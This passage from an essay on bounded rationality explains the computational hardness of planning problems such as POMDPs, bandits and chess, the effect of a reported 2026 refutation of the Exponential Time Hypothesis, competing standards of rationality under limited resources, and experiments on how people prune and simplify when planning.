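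The problem is easier in one respect without observations, because a policy is then just a list of actions, one for each step, and anyone can quickly check how well it does. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying all the groups. The POMDP without observations is NP-complete. With observations, the policy is a table with exponentially many rows, so even writing it down may be impractical.

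Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that an agent most likely could not carry out an optimal policy efficiently, with polynomial time and memory at each step, even after an unlimited amount of preparation. They were not writing about people, but their result bears on the policies that people don't compute from scratch because evolution, culture and schooling have developed them over a very long time. Such preparation may produce very good rules of thumb, but not optimal ones for POMDPs in general.

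Planning can be hard even with full observation. Chess has 4.8 × 10^44 states, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states is no use. The rules still fit on a few pages because they describe the states in terms of pieces and squares instead of listing them. Everyday problems can also have short descriptions but many states. A hundred restaurants, each either open or closed, give about 10^30 states. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000), by Martin Mundhenk and colleagues, shows that when problems are described this compactly, an optimal policy can be provably impossible to compute in polynomial time.

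Finding an optimal policy is harder with several agents. If two people share a goal but see different things, and each must act on what they have seen, finding their best joint policy takes more than polynomial time, even over a short horizon. This has been proved, as it has for chess on large boards.

### Planning without a last step

Backward induction starts from a problem's last step, so it can't be used on a problem that has none. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that some questions about such problems are *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case, however long it runs. One is whether a planning problem has a plan, of any length, whose chance of success exceeds a given threshold. Another is whether an infinite-horizon POMDP has a policy whose expected reward exceeds a given threshold. The POMDP question is undecidable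 whether the agent adds up rewards at full value, averages them over time or discounts later ones.

Undecidability matters least for people of the results so far, though it sounds the strongest. When future rewards are discounted, only the exact question is undecidable, and an approximate answer can always be computed in principle. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and loses 5 per cent of its value with every step of delay. All rewards after the ninetieth step together make up less than 1 per cent of the largest possible total, so a planner can ignore them with little loss. Without discounting, even approximation can be undecidable. But people live finite lives, and some algorithm could solve the problem of planning for even a long one, although running it could take longer than the life itself.

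### A problem that is easier than it looks

Writers on bounded rationality sometimes illustrate intractability with a tractable problem, as the textbook chapter by Evans and colleagues does with simple *bandit problems*. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown pay-out rates, and each pull yields both money and information. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has done best so far against trying the others. This is a POMDP whose hidden state is the pay-out rates, and searching all possible histories would indeed take exponentially long.

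However, the statistician John Gittins found in the 1970s that the standard version has a simple solution. In this version, the gambler can play for ever but discounts later winnings, the machines are independent, and each machine changes only when it is played. Gittins showed that each machine can be given a score that doesn't depend on the others. This score, called the *Gittins index*, comes from comparing the machine with a fixed payment per pull. The gambler can play the machine for a while and then switch to the payment for good, or take the payment from the start. The index is the payment at which these two options are equally good. Always playing the machine with the highest index is an optimal policy.

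Suppose a gambler has never tried a machine that pays 1 or nothing, considers every pay-out rate equally likely and discounts future payments by 10 per cent per pull. The expected payment is 0.5, but the machine's Gittins index is about 0.70, because the gambler can learn about the machine and leave if it turns out badly. Using the index takes far less computation than solving the whole problem at once. Ten machines with a hundred possible states each have 10^20 joint states, but the index requires solving only ten separate problems with a hundred states each.

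The theorem does not apply when the number of pulls is fixed, so with two machines and a hundred pulls, for example, the index may not give the best choice. Backward induction can still find it. Only the numbers of wins and losses on each machine matter, not their order, which leaves about 4.6 million cases, and an ordinary computer can manage that many.

Small changes can make the problem hard again. In *restless* bandit problems, machines change even when nobody is playing them. A doctor who can visit only one of ten patients at a time faces this problem, because the other nine may get better or worse in the meantime. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1999 that restless bandits are PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. The index theorem also fails when there are switching costs, as when a tourist choosing a restaurant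 each evening has to walk across town to eat somewhere different from the night before.

The general difficulty of planning therefore can't explain why someone plays ordinary bandits badly, just as it can't explain poor performance on the small POMDPs from the laboratory studies.

### What changed in October 2026

Many claims about exponential time depend on a conjecture, and an important one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), turned out to be false in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It states that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each with three alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

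OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, which Fortnow explained two days later in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the algorithm takes

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. The exponent is still large, but it grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so no constant c works. Anthropic published a separate refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), with a core algorithm that an internal Claude model had found on 16 October without human input. Both companies also produced proofs that a computer has checked. By the end of November there was a simpler refutation as well, as Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

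Researchers had used ETH to show that many other problems need a lot of time. These lower bounds may still be true, but now that ETH has been refuted, they need another argument. Fortnow's examples include a bound on how fast any algorithm can find k people who all know one another in a large network.

One of them is about POMDPs in which every observation is at least somewhat informative. In 2022, Noah Golowich, Ankur Moitra and Dhruv Rohatgi found an algorithm that gets close to the optimum for these POMDPs in quasipolynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. They also proved that, assuming ETH, no algorithm could do substantially better. Their algorithm still works, but planning in such POMDPs may now turn out to be easier than they thought.

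The completeness results don't depend on ETH. A completeness proof gives a translation between problems, and that translation is as valid now as it was in September. Undecidability is unaffected for a similar reason, and the exponential lower bound for generalised chess never relied on a conjecture. The PSPACE results imply that planning takes more than polynomial time only if P and PSPACE differ. Whether they differ is an open question, and so is P versus NP, as Fortnow noted on 3 December 2026. Even a proof that P equals NP would not settle the matter for POMDPs, because PSPACE might still be larger than P.

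The new algorithm does not help with NP problems in general. Fortnow points out that it offers nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The algorithm does not help with real 3-SAT problems either. Stefan Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's fastest version tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

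The episode is still a reason to be careful with conjectures that rest on decades of failed attempts. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, had listed his reasons for believing that P and NP differ about two years earlier, and he published them in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He gave some weight to the failed attempts, but more to completeness, since a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would solve every problem in NP. ETH had much less support of this kind, as refuting it doesn't change the status of the travelling salesman problem. The conjecture that POMDPs have no polynomial-time algorithm has more, because such an algorithm would solve every problem in PSPACE.

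### Hard cases and ordinary ones

All these results are about the worst case. If a problem is PSPACE-complete and P differs from PSPACE, every polynomial-time algorithm must fail on some inputs, but those inputs could be rare and strange. The POMDPs in Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's proof encode logical puzzles, and planning a career or a holiday probably doesn't have quite the same structure. Worst-case hardness can be a poor guide to practical difficulty, as with 3-SAT, which is NP-complete even though engineers routinely solve large instances from industry. Fortnow accepts that P and NP could differ while existing solvers and neural networks "work just fine on the problems we actually care about."

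This objection is correct, and it limits how far complexity theory supports the first step of the argument. The theorems rule out a method that always finds an optimal policy quickly, but they don't show that any particular person faced a hard problem. Calling the problem a POMDP doesn't show that either, because easy problems, such as choosing a sandwich, can also be POMDPs.

A related difficulty is that ordinary chess is played on a board of fixed size, and a growth rate has no consequences for a single board. In principle, anyone could play perfectly by looking up the best moves in a finished table. Draughts (checkers) shows that this matters in practice. On an n-by-n board it is EXPTIME-complete, like chess, but in 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that the ordinary game is a draw with perfect play. The team needed to examine only a small fraction of the game's roughly 5 ×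 10^20 positions.

Chess has about 10^24 times as many positions as draughts. A table with an entry for every chess position, stored at one silicon atom per entry, would have about a three-thousandth of the mass of the Moon. A proof could be much smaller than the table, so chess may still be solved one day. But even if a future data centre solves it, Kasparov could not have done so himself. If a proof had to cover only the square root of the number of positions, which is roughly the number the standard search method examines in the best case, he would have needed more than 200 trillion years at three positions a second.

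For a theory of human error, then, the useful comparison is between the work a problem requires and the work a person can do in the time available. It needs no complexity classes and applies even to a single chessboard. By this measure, far more problems are hard, because people are so slow at explicit calculation. A laptop can solve the doctor's ten-day problem in about a second, but a person working through one decision point a second would need four days without sleep.

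### Settling for nearly optimal

The most serious objection is that people don't need the best policy. If a nearly optimal policy were easy to find, the difficulty of finding the best one would explain only small losses, not why someone ended up far below the optimum.

Christopher Lusena, Judy Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved in 2001 that, unless P equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a policy within a fixed percentage of the best one for every finite-horizon POMDP. But this is another worst-case result, and programs often do well without a guarantee. In 2010 the program POMCP, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all, played a version of Battleship with about 10^18 states and a version of Pac-Man with about 10^56 states, in which the player sees only part of the maze. It did better than simpler methods in both games, but nobody can compute the optimum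 to measure how far it fell short.

Some POMDPs also have features that make them easier to solve. Golowich and colleagues' algorithm depends on informative observations, and other researchers have found fast approximations for problems in which the agent's beliefs stay within a small range. Everyday problems often have both features. For example, a traveller who takes a wrong turning usually finds out at the next street sign, and doesn't have to keep track of every place they might be.

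So the objection succeeds for many everyday problems. It doesn't affect the first step of the argument, which is about optimal solutions, but it weakens the inference from "this problem is intractable" to "this large error is understandable". The inference still holds in chess because an approximation that is easy for a computer may be hard for a person. A modern phone plays better than any human being by examining an enormous number of positions, which a player at the board can't do. Whether people have good approximations of their own has to be determined separately for each problem.

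### Tractable cognition

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij applies the same mathematics to theories of the mind. Her *tractable cognition thesis* (2008) holds that people can only have mental abilities that a realistic amount of computation could produce. If a function is intractable, any theory that says people compute it must therefore be wrong. This rules out models that describe people as perfect planners in arbitrary POMDPs.

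Van Rooij doesn't think that polynomial time is the right standard. Some problems are exponentially hard only in one feature of the input, and are manageable whenever that feature is small. An algorithm might take 2^k × n steps, where n is the size of the whole problem and k is, say, the number of goals that conflict with one another. With n = 1,000 and k = 10, this makes about a million steps. If k were also 1,000, the number of steps would have more than 300 digits. Theorists call such problems *fixed-parameter tractable*, and van Rooij suggests that human abilities belong to this class. (Proofs that a problem falls outside the class usually need a conjecture as well. ETH would have implied it, and the refutation leaves it open.)

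Van Rooij, Johan Kwisthout and Todd Wareham argued in 2011 that even approximate Bayesian inference is intractable in general. A theorist who says that people handle an intractable problem well enough by approximating therefore also has to explain what makes the inputs people meet easier than the worst ones. This requirement seems fair, and psychologists can look for the features that make those inputs easier.

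The thesis only partly supports the argument that computational limits explain human error. It supports the claim that people can't be optimal in every situation. But it also implies that where people do perform well, their problems have some structure that makes good performance possible with little computation. In those situations people may be able to follow an optimal policy, so their errors need a different explanation from computational limits.

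The thesis applies to theories of limited agents too. Finding the best shortcut can itself be a hard problem, so a model in which people always find it needs an account of how they do. Mundhenk proved in *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) that, for a POMDP with a finite number of steps, finding the best policy with a short description is complete for a class that contains NP and lies within PSPACE.

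## What it means to do well with limited resources

A chess player who can't work out the best move can still choose sensibly, given the time on the clock. The argument about human error depends on a similar assumption, that people use their limited time, memory and computing power tolerably well. The optimal policy can't be used to test this assumption, because its definition ignores the work of finding it. Several other standards take that work into account. The same move can meet one of them and fail another, mainly because some apply to the thinking behind the move and others to the player's general method.

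### Taking the first good option

In 1955 Simon proposed that people look for an acceptable option instead of the best one. The agent sets an *aspiration level*, the lowest result it would count as satisfactory, then examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level. Simon named this *satisficing* the following year. It can save a lot of work. Simon tried the approach on two positions from the middle of a chess game. In each, the next eight moves by each side could go in about 10^24 ways, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

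One objection is that a rational person selling a house prefers $25,000 to $16,000, even if both prices are satisfactory. One of Simon's answers was that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Even a seller who prefers the higher price then does best by setting a minimum and taking the first offer above it. The right minimum is the price the seller can expect to get by holding out.

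Suppose a seller has three days left and receives one offer a day, which is equally likely to be any price between $200,000 and $300,000. On the last day the seller has to take the offer, which is $250,000 on average. So on the second day they should accept anything above $250,000. That raises the price they can expect from the last two days to $262,500, so on the first day they should accept only offers above $262,500.

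To calculate these minimums, the seller has to know how likely every offer is. Simon thought real sellers start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. More generally, he suggested that people's aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are scarce. Satisficing needs some rule like this, because a low enough aspiration level makes any choice satisfactory. For example, a chess player who aimed only to avoid checkmate on the next move would find almost any move satisfactory.

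Satisficing can lead to odd choices even when a person's aspirations are sensible. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, imagines someone booking a hotel who wants at least three stars, a continental breakfast, a price under $150 and a location within five miles of her conference. She passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and books a barely acceptable one at the top of her price range. If she saw the two rooms side by side, she would probably change her mind. Thorstad thinks satisficing can be a rational way to search, but that "good enough" is a poor definition of a rational choice. Under that definition, a seller could rationally turn down extra money that came with no delay or risk, because the lower price was already satisfactory.

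### The value of thinking

In 1971 the British statistician I. J. Good defined *type II rationality* as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A player who is rational in this sense keeps thinking about a move as long as the expected improvement is worth more than the time. Conlisk's *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996) traces a similar idea in economics to William Baumol and Richard Quandt, who wrote in 1964 of an "optimally imperfect decision", where the expected gain from a little more calculation equals its cost.

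Russell and his colleague Eric Wefald turned this into a way of deciding whether to think, by calculating the *value of computation*:

value of computation = expected value of the best action after thinking − value of the best action now − cost of thinking

Suppose a player is choosing between two moves. Move 1 wins with probability 0.55. Move 2 looks like 0.50, but more thought will show it to be 0.35 or 0.65, with equal chance. A player who moves immediately plays move 1 and expects 0.55. A player who thinks first will play move 2 if it turns out to be worth 0.65, and move 1 otherwise. This player expects

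½ × 0.65 + ½ × 0.55 = 0.60

Thinking raises the expected result by 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if the clock time it uses reduces winning chances later in the game by less than 0.05.

This gain comes entirely from the chance that the player will change moves. If further thought could only lead the player to value move 2 at 0.46 or 0.54, the player would choose move 1 either way and should not spend time on it. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes Russell and Wefald's work, lists this as one of two situations in which computation is pointless. The other is when the gain is too small to justify the time.

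Valuing thought one step at a time can make a player stop too soon. Suppose it takes two minutes to find out whether move 2 is worth 0.35 or 0.65, and the first minute alone reveals nothing. A player who considers only the next minute will see no gain in it and stop, even if the two minutes are worth much less than 0.05 to the player.

A bigger difficulty is that the player needs to know roughly what thinking could reveal before starting to think. A grandmaster may have a feel for this after thousands of similar positions, but a beginner doesn't. Working it out also takes time, which the formula leaves out.

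### The best program for the machine

For this reason Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), argued that type II rationality, at least on their reading of Good, optimises the wrong thing. It requires the best sequence of thoughts for each decision, but choosing that sequence takes computation too, and is often harder than choosing the action. They proposed to judge the agent's program instead. An agent has *bounded optimality* if it runs the program that does best among all those its hardware can run:

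l* = argmax over l in L(M) of Σ p(E) × V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine and L(M) is the set of programs it can run. The sum covers the environments E that the agent might meet, each weighted by its probability p(E). V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs program l in E. Because the environment keeps changing while the program runs, V already accounts for the time spent thinking, including time spent deciding what to think about.

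A chess program that searches every line to the end would eventually find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian note that it might take 10^50 times too long. It would lose every serious game on time, so it is a terrible program by the standard of bounded optimality. An old PC with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Because that number is finite, at least one program must get the best average result against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules. Bounded optimality is therefore always achievable, although nobody knows which program achieves it in chess.

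Russell and Subramanian did find the best programs for simpler tasks, such as a machine that reads addresses and has to sort each letter before the next one arrives. In one of their examples, the machine can use three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If it always has eight seconds, it should run only the slowest. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first ten seconds, starting with the slowest procedure is worth 0.21 on average, and starting with the five-second one is worth 0.25. The best program depends on the environment as well as the machine.

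Even a bounded-optimal program makes mistakes. In a game, it may misplay a type of position too rare to justify the time or memory needed to handle it, and unless it chooses at random, it will make the same mistake whenever that position comes up. Limited resources can therefore cause systematic errors in an agent running the best program its hardware allows.

The best program also depends heavily on which environments the sum includes. If it includes only the final position of Kasparov's second game against Deep Blue, the best program plays the move that draws without calculating anything. If it includes every game that a grandmaster might play, the best program may well resign an occasional drawn position. There is no agreed list of environments for a human life.

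Lieder and Griffiths applied the idea to people. In their *resource rationality* the machine is a brain, and the programs are the *heuristics*, or mental shortcuts, that it can carry out. For a single decision, the best heuristic is

h* = argmax over h in H(B) of { E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of h] }

H(B) is the set of heuristics that brain B can use. The cost covers the time and mental resources that the person could have spent on something else. An engineer can look up what a computer can run, but psychologists have to guess what belongs in H(B) and the cost of each mental operation. They then compare the resulting predictions with behaviour and revise their guesses, which is why critics complain that they can choose the costs after the fact. Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a method for building models, and wrote in 2020 that it was too early to know how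 resource-rational people are.

### Where softmax choice comes from

Another approach avoids describing the machine by measuring the cost of a decision in units of information. The agent starts with a *default policy* p₀, the probabilities with which it would act if it did no thinking, and pays for moving away from it. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) gives the quantity to maximise, which in the notation used so far is

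Σ p(a) Q(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) log( p(a) / p₀(a) )

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the agent keeps to its default and grows as the agent departs from it. Each unit of divergence subtracts 1/β from the objective.

Softmax choice follows in a few lines. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the derivation includes a multiplier λ for that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero gives

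Q(a) − (1/β) [ log( p(a) / p₀(a) ) + 1 ] − λ = 0

Solving for p(a) gives

p(a) = p₀(a) exp(β Q(a)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity is concave in p, so this is its maximum. If the default treats all actions alike, p₀ cancels out and leaves the ordinary softmax rule.

*Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) extends the same trade-off to sequences of choices. At β = 0 the agent now follows its default, which may favor some actions over others.

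An uneven default can produce systematic error. At β = 10, a player with an even default chooses a move worth 0.55 over one worth 0.50 about 62 per cent of the time. If habit gives the worse move 90 per cent of the default probability, the player chooses the better one only about 15 per cent of the time.

The derivation justifies softmax choice only for an agent whose cost of departing from a default has the form the formula assumes. For such an agent, no other policy strikes a better balance between reward and cost. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) derive this form of cost from axioms and present the trade-off as a normative criterion, but there is good reason to doubt that a chess player's costs have this form. The formula also uses the true value Q(a) of every action, so it still doesn't account for how hard a mistake is to see.

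An agent can show softmax behaviour without weighing the resources its thinking uses. If it adds random errors from a Gumbel distribution to its estimates and then takes the highest, it follows exactly the same rule. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes an agent that samples options at random until its resources run out, and only appears to an outside observer to be trading reward against information. One simple version draws an action from the default distribution, accepts it with probability exp(β(Q(a) − Qmax)), where Qmax is the value of the best action, and otherwise draws again. This produces the softmax formula exactly.

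### One move, several verdicts

Suppose the player choosing between the two moves is short of time and plays move 1 at once. Another minute of thought would have shown that move 2 was worth 0.65, but spending that minute would have reduced the player's later chances of winning by 0.03.

Move 1 is an error by the standard of the optimal policy, because it lowers the chance of winning by 0.10. A satisficer who aspired to an even chance of winning did nothing wrong, but one who wanted at least 0.60 stopped too early. By Good's standard, the player should have thought for longer, because the expected gain from thinking was 0.05 and the time it took was worth only 0.03. This would still be true if move 2 had turned out to be worth 0.35 and the player had luckily saved a minute. Conlisk gives a similar example, in which he walked into a post while watching a bird. His family called it a dumb move,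 but he could have claimed that, given how lamp posts are spaced, bird-watching was worth the risk.

Under bounded optimality, playing move 1 at once may be the right choice. Suppose that checking whether a position needs more thought lowers the player's winning chances by 0.01 each time, and that only one position in ten needs it. If further thought in those positions raises winning chances by 0.02, after allowing for the time it takes, then checking every time gains 0.002 per move on average but loses 0.01. Unless the player has a quicker test, the better program for time trouble is to play the first sound move. It was the wrong program for this position, but the player couldn't have known that without checking. Resource rationality leads to the same conclusion if the psychologist has described the player's abilities correctly. The conclusion changes if a strong player can recognise such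 positions at a glance.

The information-cost model gives only probabilities. With β = 10 and an even default, it predicts that the player will choose move 1 in about 27 per cent of positions like this one.

Thorstad recommends judging the move and the method separately, which removes some of the disagreement. In his later work, Simon instead called behaviour "procedurally rational" when it results from appropriate deliberation, so that a good method makes the move rational too. Thorstad objects that people usually take back an answer when a sensible shortcut has led them to a wrong one. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many intelligent people quickly answer that the ball costs ten cents. The correct answer is five cents. Answering quickly may be a good habit for small sums, but people don't defend the wrong answer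 on the grounds that it saved time.

Thorstad seems right about this, and Kasparov's resignation in game 2 is another example. After his team showed him the draw, he didn't claim that resigning had been correct given his limited ability to calculate. A move can be a mistake even if it came from a good method. So people's limits can explain their errors even if those errors aren't rational.

### Deciding how to decide

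If thinking about a move takes effort, so does deciding how long to think about it. Conlisk writes P for the original problem and F(P) for the problem of how much effort to spend on P. Deciding how much effort to spend on F(P) is a third problem, F(F(P)), and so on without end. He asks why somebody who can't find the best answer to P should be able to find the best answer to F(P), which is often more complicated. He thinks some process other than optimisation, such as learning, has to end the series. As a practical compromise, he advises economists to model P and F(P) and ignore the rest.

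Satisficers stop at the first option that is good enough, but Thorstad points out that they still face the problem, because they have to choose an aspiration level, an order in which to look at the options, and a way of adjusting the level later.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives the most detailed defence of models in which a limited agent chooses the best way to decide. He imagines somebody who can take $100 or bet on a given 500-digit number, winning $200 if it is not prime and nothing if it is. This person could guess, start calculating, or buy a book of algorithms. Lipman adds each possibility to the model as a new option, then adds the person's uncertainty about the new options, then the ways of reducing that uncertainty, and so on. He proves that this process reaches a point where there is nothing left to add, though getting there may take infinitely many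 steps. The agent then takes whichever option looks best. Only the modeller has to work through the steps, so it is consistent to assume that a limited agent chooses the best decision procedure it can see.

Lipman's result doesn't show that the agent chooses well, because he allows the agent's view of its options to be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate". Somebody convinced that most long numbers are prime would take the $100. But only about one 500-digit number in 1,150 is prime, so a person who knows this should bet without calculating anything, unless someone has picked the number as a trick. Both people choose what looks best to them without doing any arithmetic, but only the second chooses well.

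In many ordinary cases the series also settles quickly. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, calls a regress harmless if every level beyond some point leads to the same decision. Suppose an exact method gives a result worth 10 and takes effort worth 4, while a rough method gives a result worth 8 and takes effort worth 1. After subtracting effort, the rough method is better, by 7 to 6. Comparing the two methods also takes effort, which is another reason to use the rough one straight away. Mongin warns that agreement between levels isn't guaranteed. Taking effort into account can overturn the original choice, as it does here, and another level could overturn the new one.

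### Finding a good strategy

The usual reply to the regress is that agents don't choose their own methods. Russell and Subramanian have a designer choose the method. Lieder and Griffiths believe that for most human decisions, evolution, learning and childhood development have already found a good method, and the person only has to use it. This spares the person an endless series of decisions, but it doesn't explain how anything could find the method, and finding it may be harder than solving the original problem.

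Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, studied how hard it is to find a resource-rational design for a mind. They start with a list of situations, a score for each action in each situation, and a set of possible designs, each of which needs a certain amount of resources to run. The task is to find a design whose average score is above a threshold and whose resource use is below a limit. They proved that this task is NP-hard, so if P and NP differ, no algorithm can solve it reliably in polynomial time.

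A perfectly rational mind is surprisingly easy to design. A short program that examines every option and picks the best would work in any situation, but it would take far too long to run. Resource rationality reduces the computation needed for thinking by shifting the hard work to the design of the mind.

The difficulty largely remains even if evolution is blind and only produces designs that are good enough. The threshold in the proof can be set well below the best possible score, and theorists believe that random search can't solve NP-hard problems efficiently. But the proof, like most of those about planning, gives a worst-case result. It shows that no process can find a good design for every conceivable world, whereas evolution had only one world to deal with and a very long time to do it. Rich and colleagues suggest that the actual world may be "friendly", meaning that the problems it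 presents tend to be solvable, but they admit that this isn't yet an explanation.

Showing that a shortcut works doesn't explain how people came to have it. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* uses the example of guessing that the more famous competitor will win. This works well wherever fame is correlated with success, but that correlation doesn't by itself help evolution or learning discover the shortcut.

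How much the reply helps depends on what is supposed to have found the strategy. A designer can find the best program for sorting mail, but not for chess. Chess is only about 1,500 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced shortcuts specifically for it, so players must get them from practice and from other players. Learning can find good methods without finding the best ones. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) presents an algorithm that learns to approximate the optimal choice of computations, which is intractable to find exactly. People learn best from quick and frequent feedback. Someone who plays fast chess every evening will run out of time often enough to learn how long to think, but someone choosing a career may get only one or two tries and never finds out how the alternatives would have gone.

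The reply therefore explains how people can have good strategies without working them out, but doesn't show that their strategies are the best available. Lieder and Griffiths concede that we should not expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational. This doesn't undermine the argument about human error, which requires only that people use their resources tolerably well. Researchers who know what people are trying to do can check this directly, however people acquired their strategies. Imperfect heuristics are a bigger problem for models that assume people use the best possible strategy. If someone has learned only a mediocre shortcut, a modeller who assumes this will wrongly attribute the poor results to different goals or to thinking taking more time or effort.

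## Do people plan like resource-limited agents?

In a paid experiment or a game of chess, researchers usually know what people are trying to do. A poor choice there is unlikely to reflect an odd goal, so researchers can compare people's choices to those of a perfect planner and of planners with particular limits.

*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025) points out that planning experiments have mostly used simple problems, often of two steps, that people could search completely. Such experiments are little help in testing whether people plan like resource-limited agents, because someone who can examine every option doesn't have to decide which ones to ignore.

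### Stopping at a loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, gave 46 volunteers in London a larger problem. Six boxes appeared on a screen, and from each box two keys led to two other boxes. Every move won or lost a fixed amount. The volunteers had between two and eight moves, and tried to finish with as much as possible. Eight moves allow 256 sequences, which a computer can compare almost instantly, but a person who spent a second on each would need more than four minutes.

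Huys and colleagues suspected that people save effort by *pruning*, or no longer thinking about a sequence once it reaches a large loss. A sequence that loses 70 and then gains 140 is worth 70 overall, but someone who stops at the loss misses the gain. The large loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the volunteer's group. Pruning lowered winnings most in the 70 group and less in the 100 group. It didn't lower them in the 140 group, because an equally good sequence always avoided the loss.

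A model that examined every sequence to the end correctly predicted 77 per cent of the volunteers' choices, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best model predicted 91 per cent. It assumed that people could stop thinking ahead at any point, with a separate probability of stopping after a large loss (pruning), and that they were drawn to boxes that had paid well in the past. For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than elsewhere. The volunteers also weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but pruning still improved the model after Huys and colleagues allowed for this.

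One comparison suggests that the volunteers pruned because they had too much to work out. With three moves to make, they accepted a large loss to reach the gain that followed. When the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, the volunteers tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain.

But they didn't prune less when pruning hurt their results more. The estimated tendency to prune was about the same in all three groups, and Huys and colleagues concluded that pruning is a reflex. The volunteers' symptoms of depression were all mild, but those with more symptoms pruned more after large losses, even after adjusting for working memory and verbal IQ. This is only a correlation in a small sample, but it suggests that pruning depends on more than working memory capacity.

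The reflex could still be part of a bounded-optimal program, since dropping a plan that starts to look disastrous may be sensible in ordinary life. The experiment can't test this, because nobody knows how often large gains follow large losses outside the experiment.

One of the volunteers' errors is harder to blame on limited planning, because the choice required no searching ahead. When they had one move left and had to choose between gaining 20 and losing 20, they chose the loss about 40 per cent of the time. Earlier in a sequence, the losing move could lead to the biggest gain, and they seem to have kept favouring it after it had stopped being useful.

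### Paying to look ahead

Huys and colleagues had to infer what people thought about from their choices. Other psychologists made planning visible by having people guide a cartoon spider through a web in which each circle hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Before moving, participants could click on circles to see their values, but each click meant a three-second wait. The psychologists treated clicking as an MDP of its own, in which the state is what the person has uncovered so far, and worked out the best policy for an agent that incurs a fixed penalty per click.

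In the first experiment, 95 people earned 0.92 points less per round than they could have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than they would have by clicking at random. The optimal planner best explained the behavior of 45 of them. A simple rule of exploring whichever path currently looks best, which comes close to the optimum in this task, best explained the behavior of another 41.

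People also changed their approach when the web changed. In a second experiment, with 298 people, participants tended to compare the first steps when the large values were all at the start of the paths, and to follow a path to its end when they were all at the end. When another 291 people could click anywhere, those who knew that the largest values were at the end usually looked there first. The optimal planner predicted people's behavior better than combinations of known shortcuts did in seven of eight settings, though in one of them only after the psychologists added a habit of searching forwards.

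People clearly departed from the optimum in two ways. First, when the large values could be anywhere, they worked forwards from the start on 92 per cent of clicks, compared with 76 per cent for the optimal planner, though this did little harm to their performance. Second, a planner should stop once the best path is far enough ahead of the runner-up, but people responded to this gap only about a third as strongly as the optimal planner did.

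These people adapted much better than the volunteers who pruned, perhaps because their task was easier. The screen kept a record of everything they had uncovered, so they had little to remember, and they had learned beforehand where the large values could be. The results are good evidence that people can choose sensibly what to think about, but weaker evidence about planning done entirely in the head. The psychologists also used the behaviour they were explaining to estimate how much participants minded the wait that came with each click, so "optimal" means optimal for someone who minds waiting that much.

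### Leaving things out of the problem

A planner can also save effort by simplifying the problem before searching for a solution, as a chess player does by thinking about only one corner of the board. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people leave out the right things.

In their first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model assumes that people plan with a mental map that contains only some of the obstacles. It scores a map c by

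value of c = result of using c's plan in the real maze − number of obstacles in c

Each step in the maze loses the person one point. An obstacle therefore belongs on the map only if leaving it out would make the person take more than one extra step.

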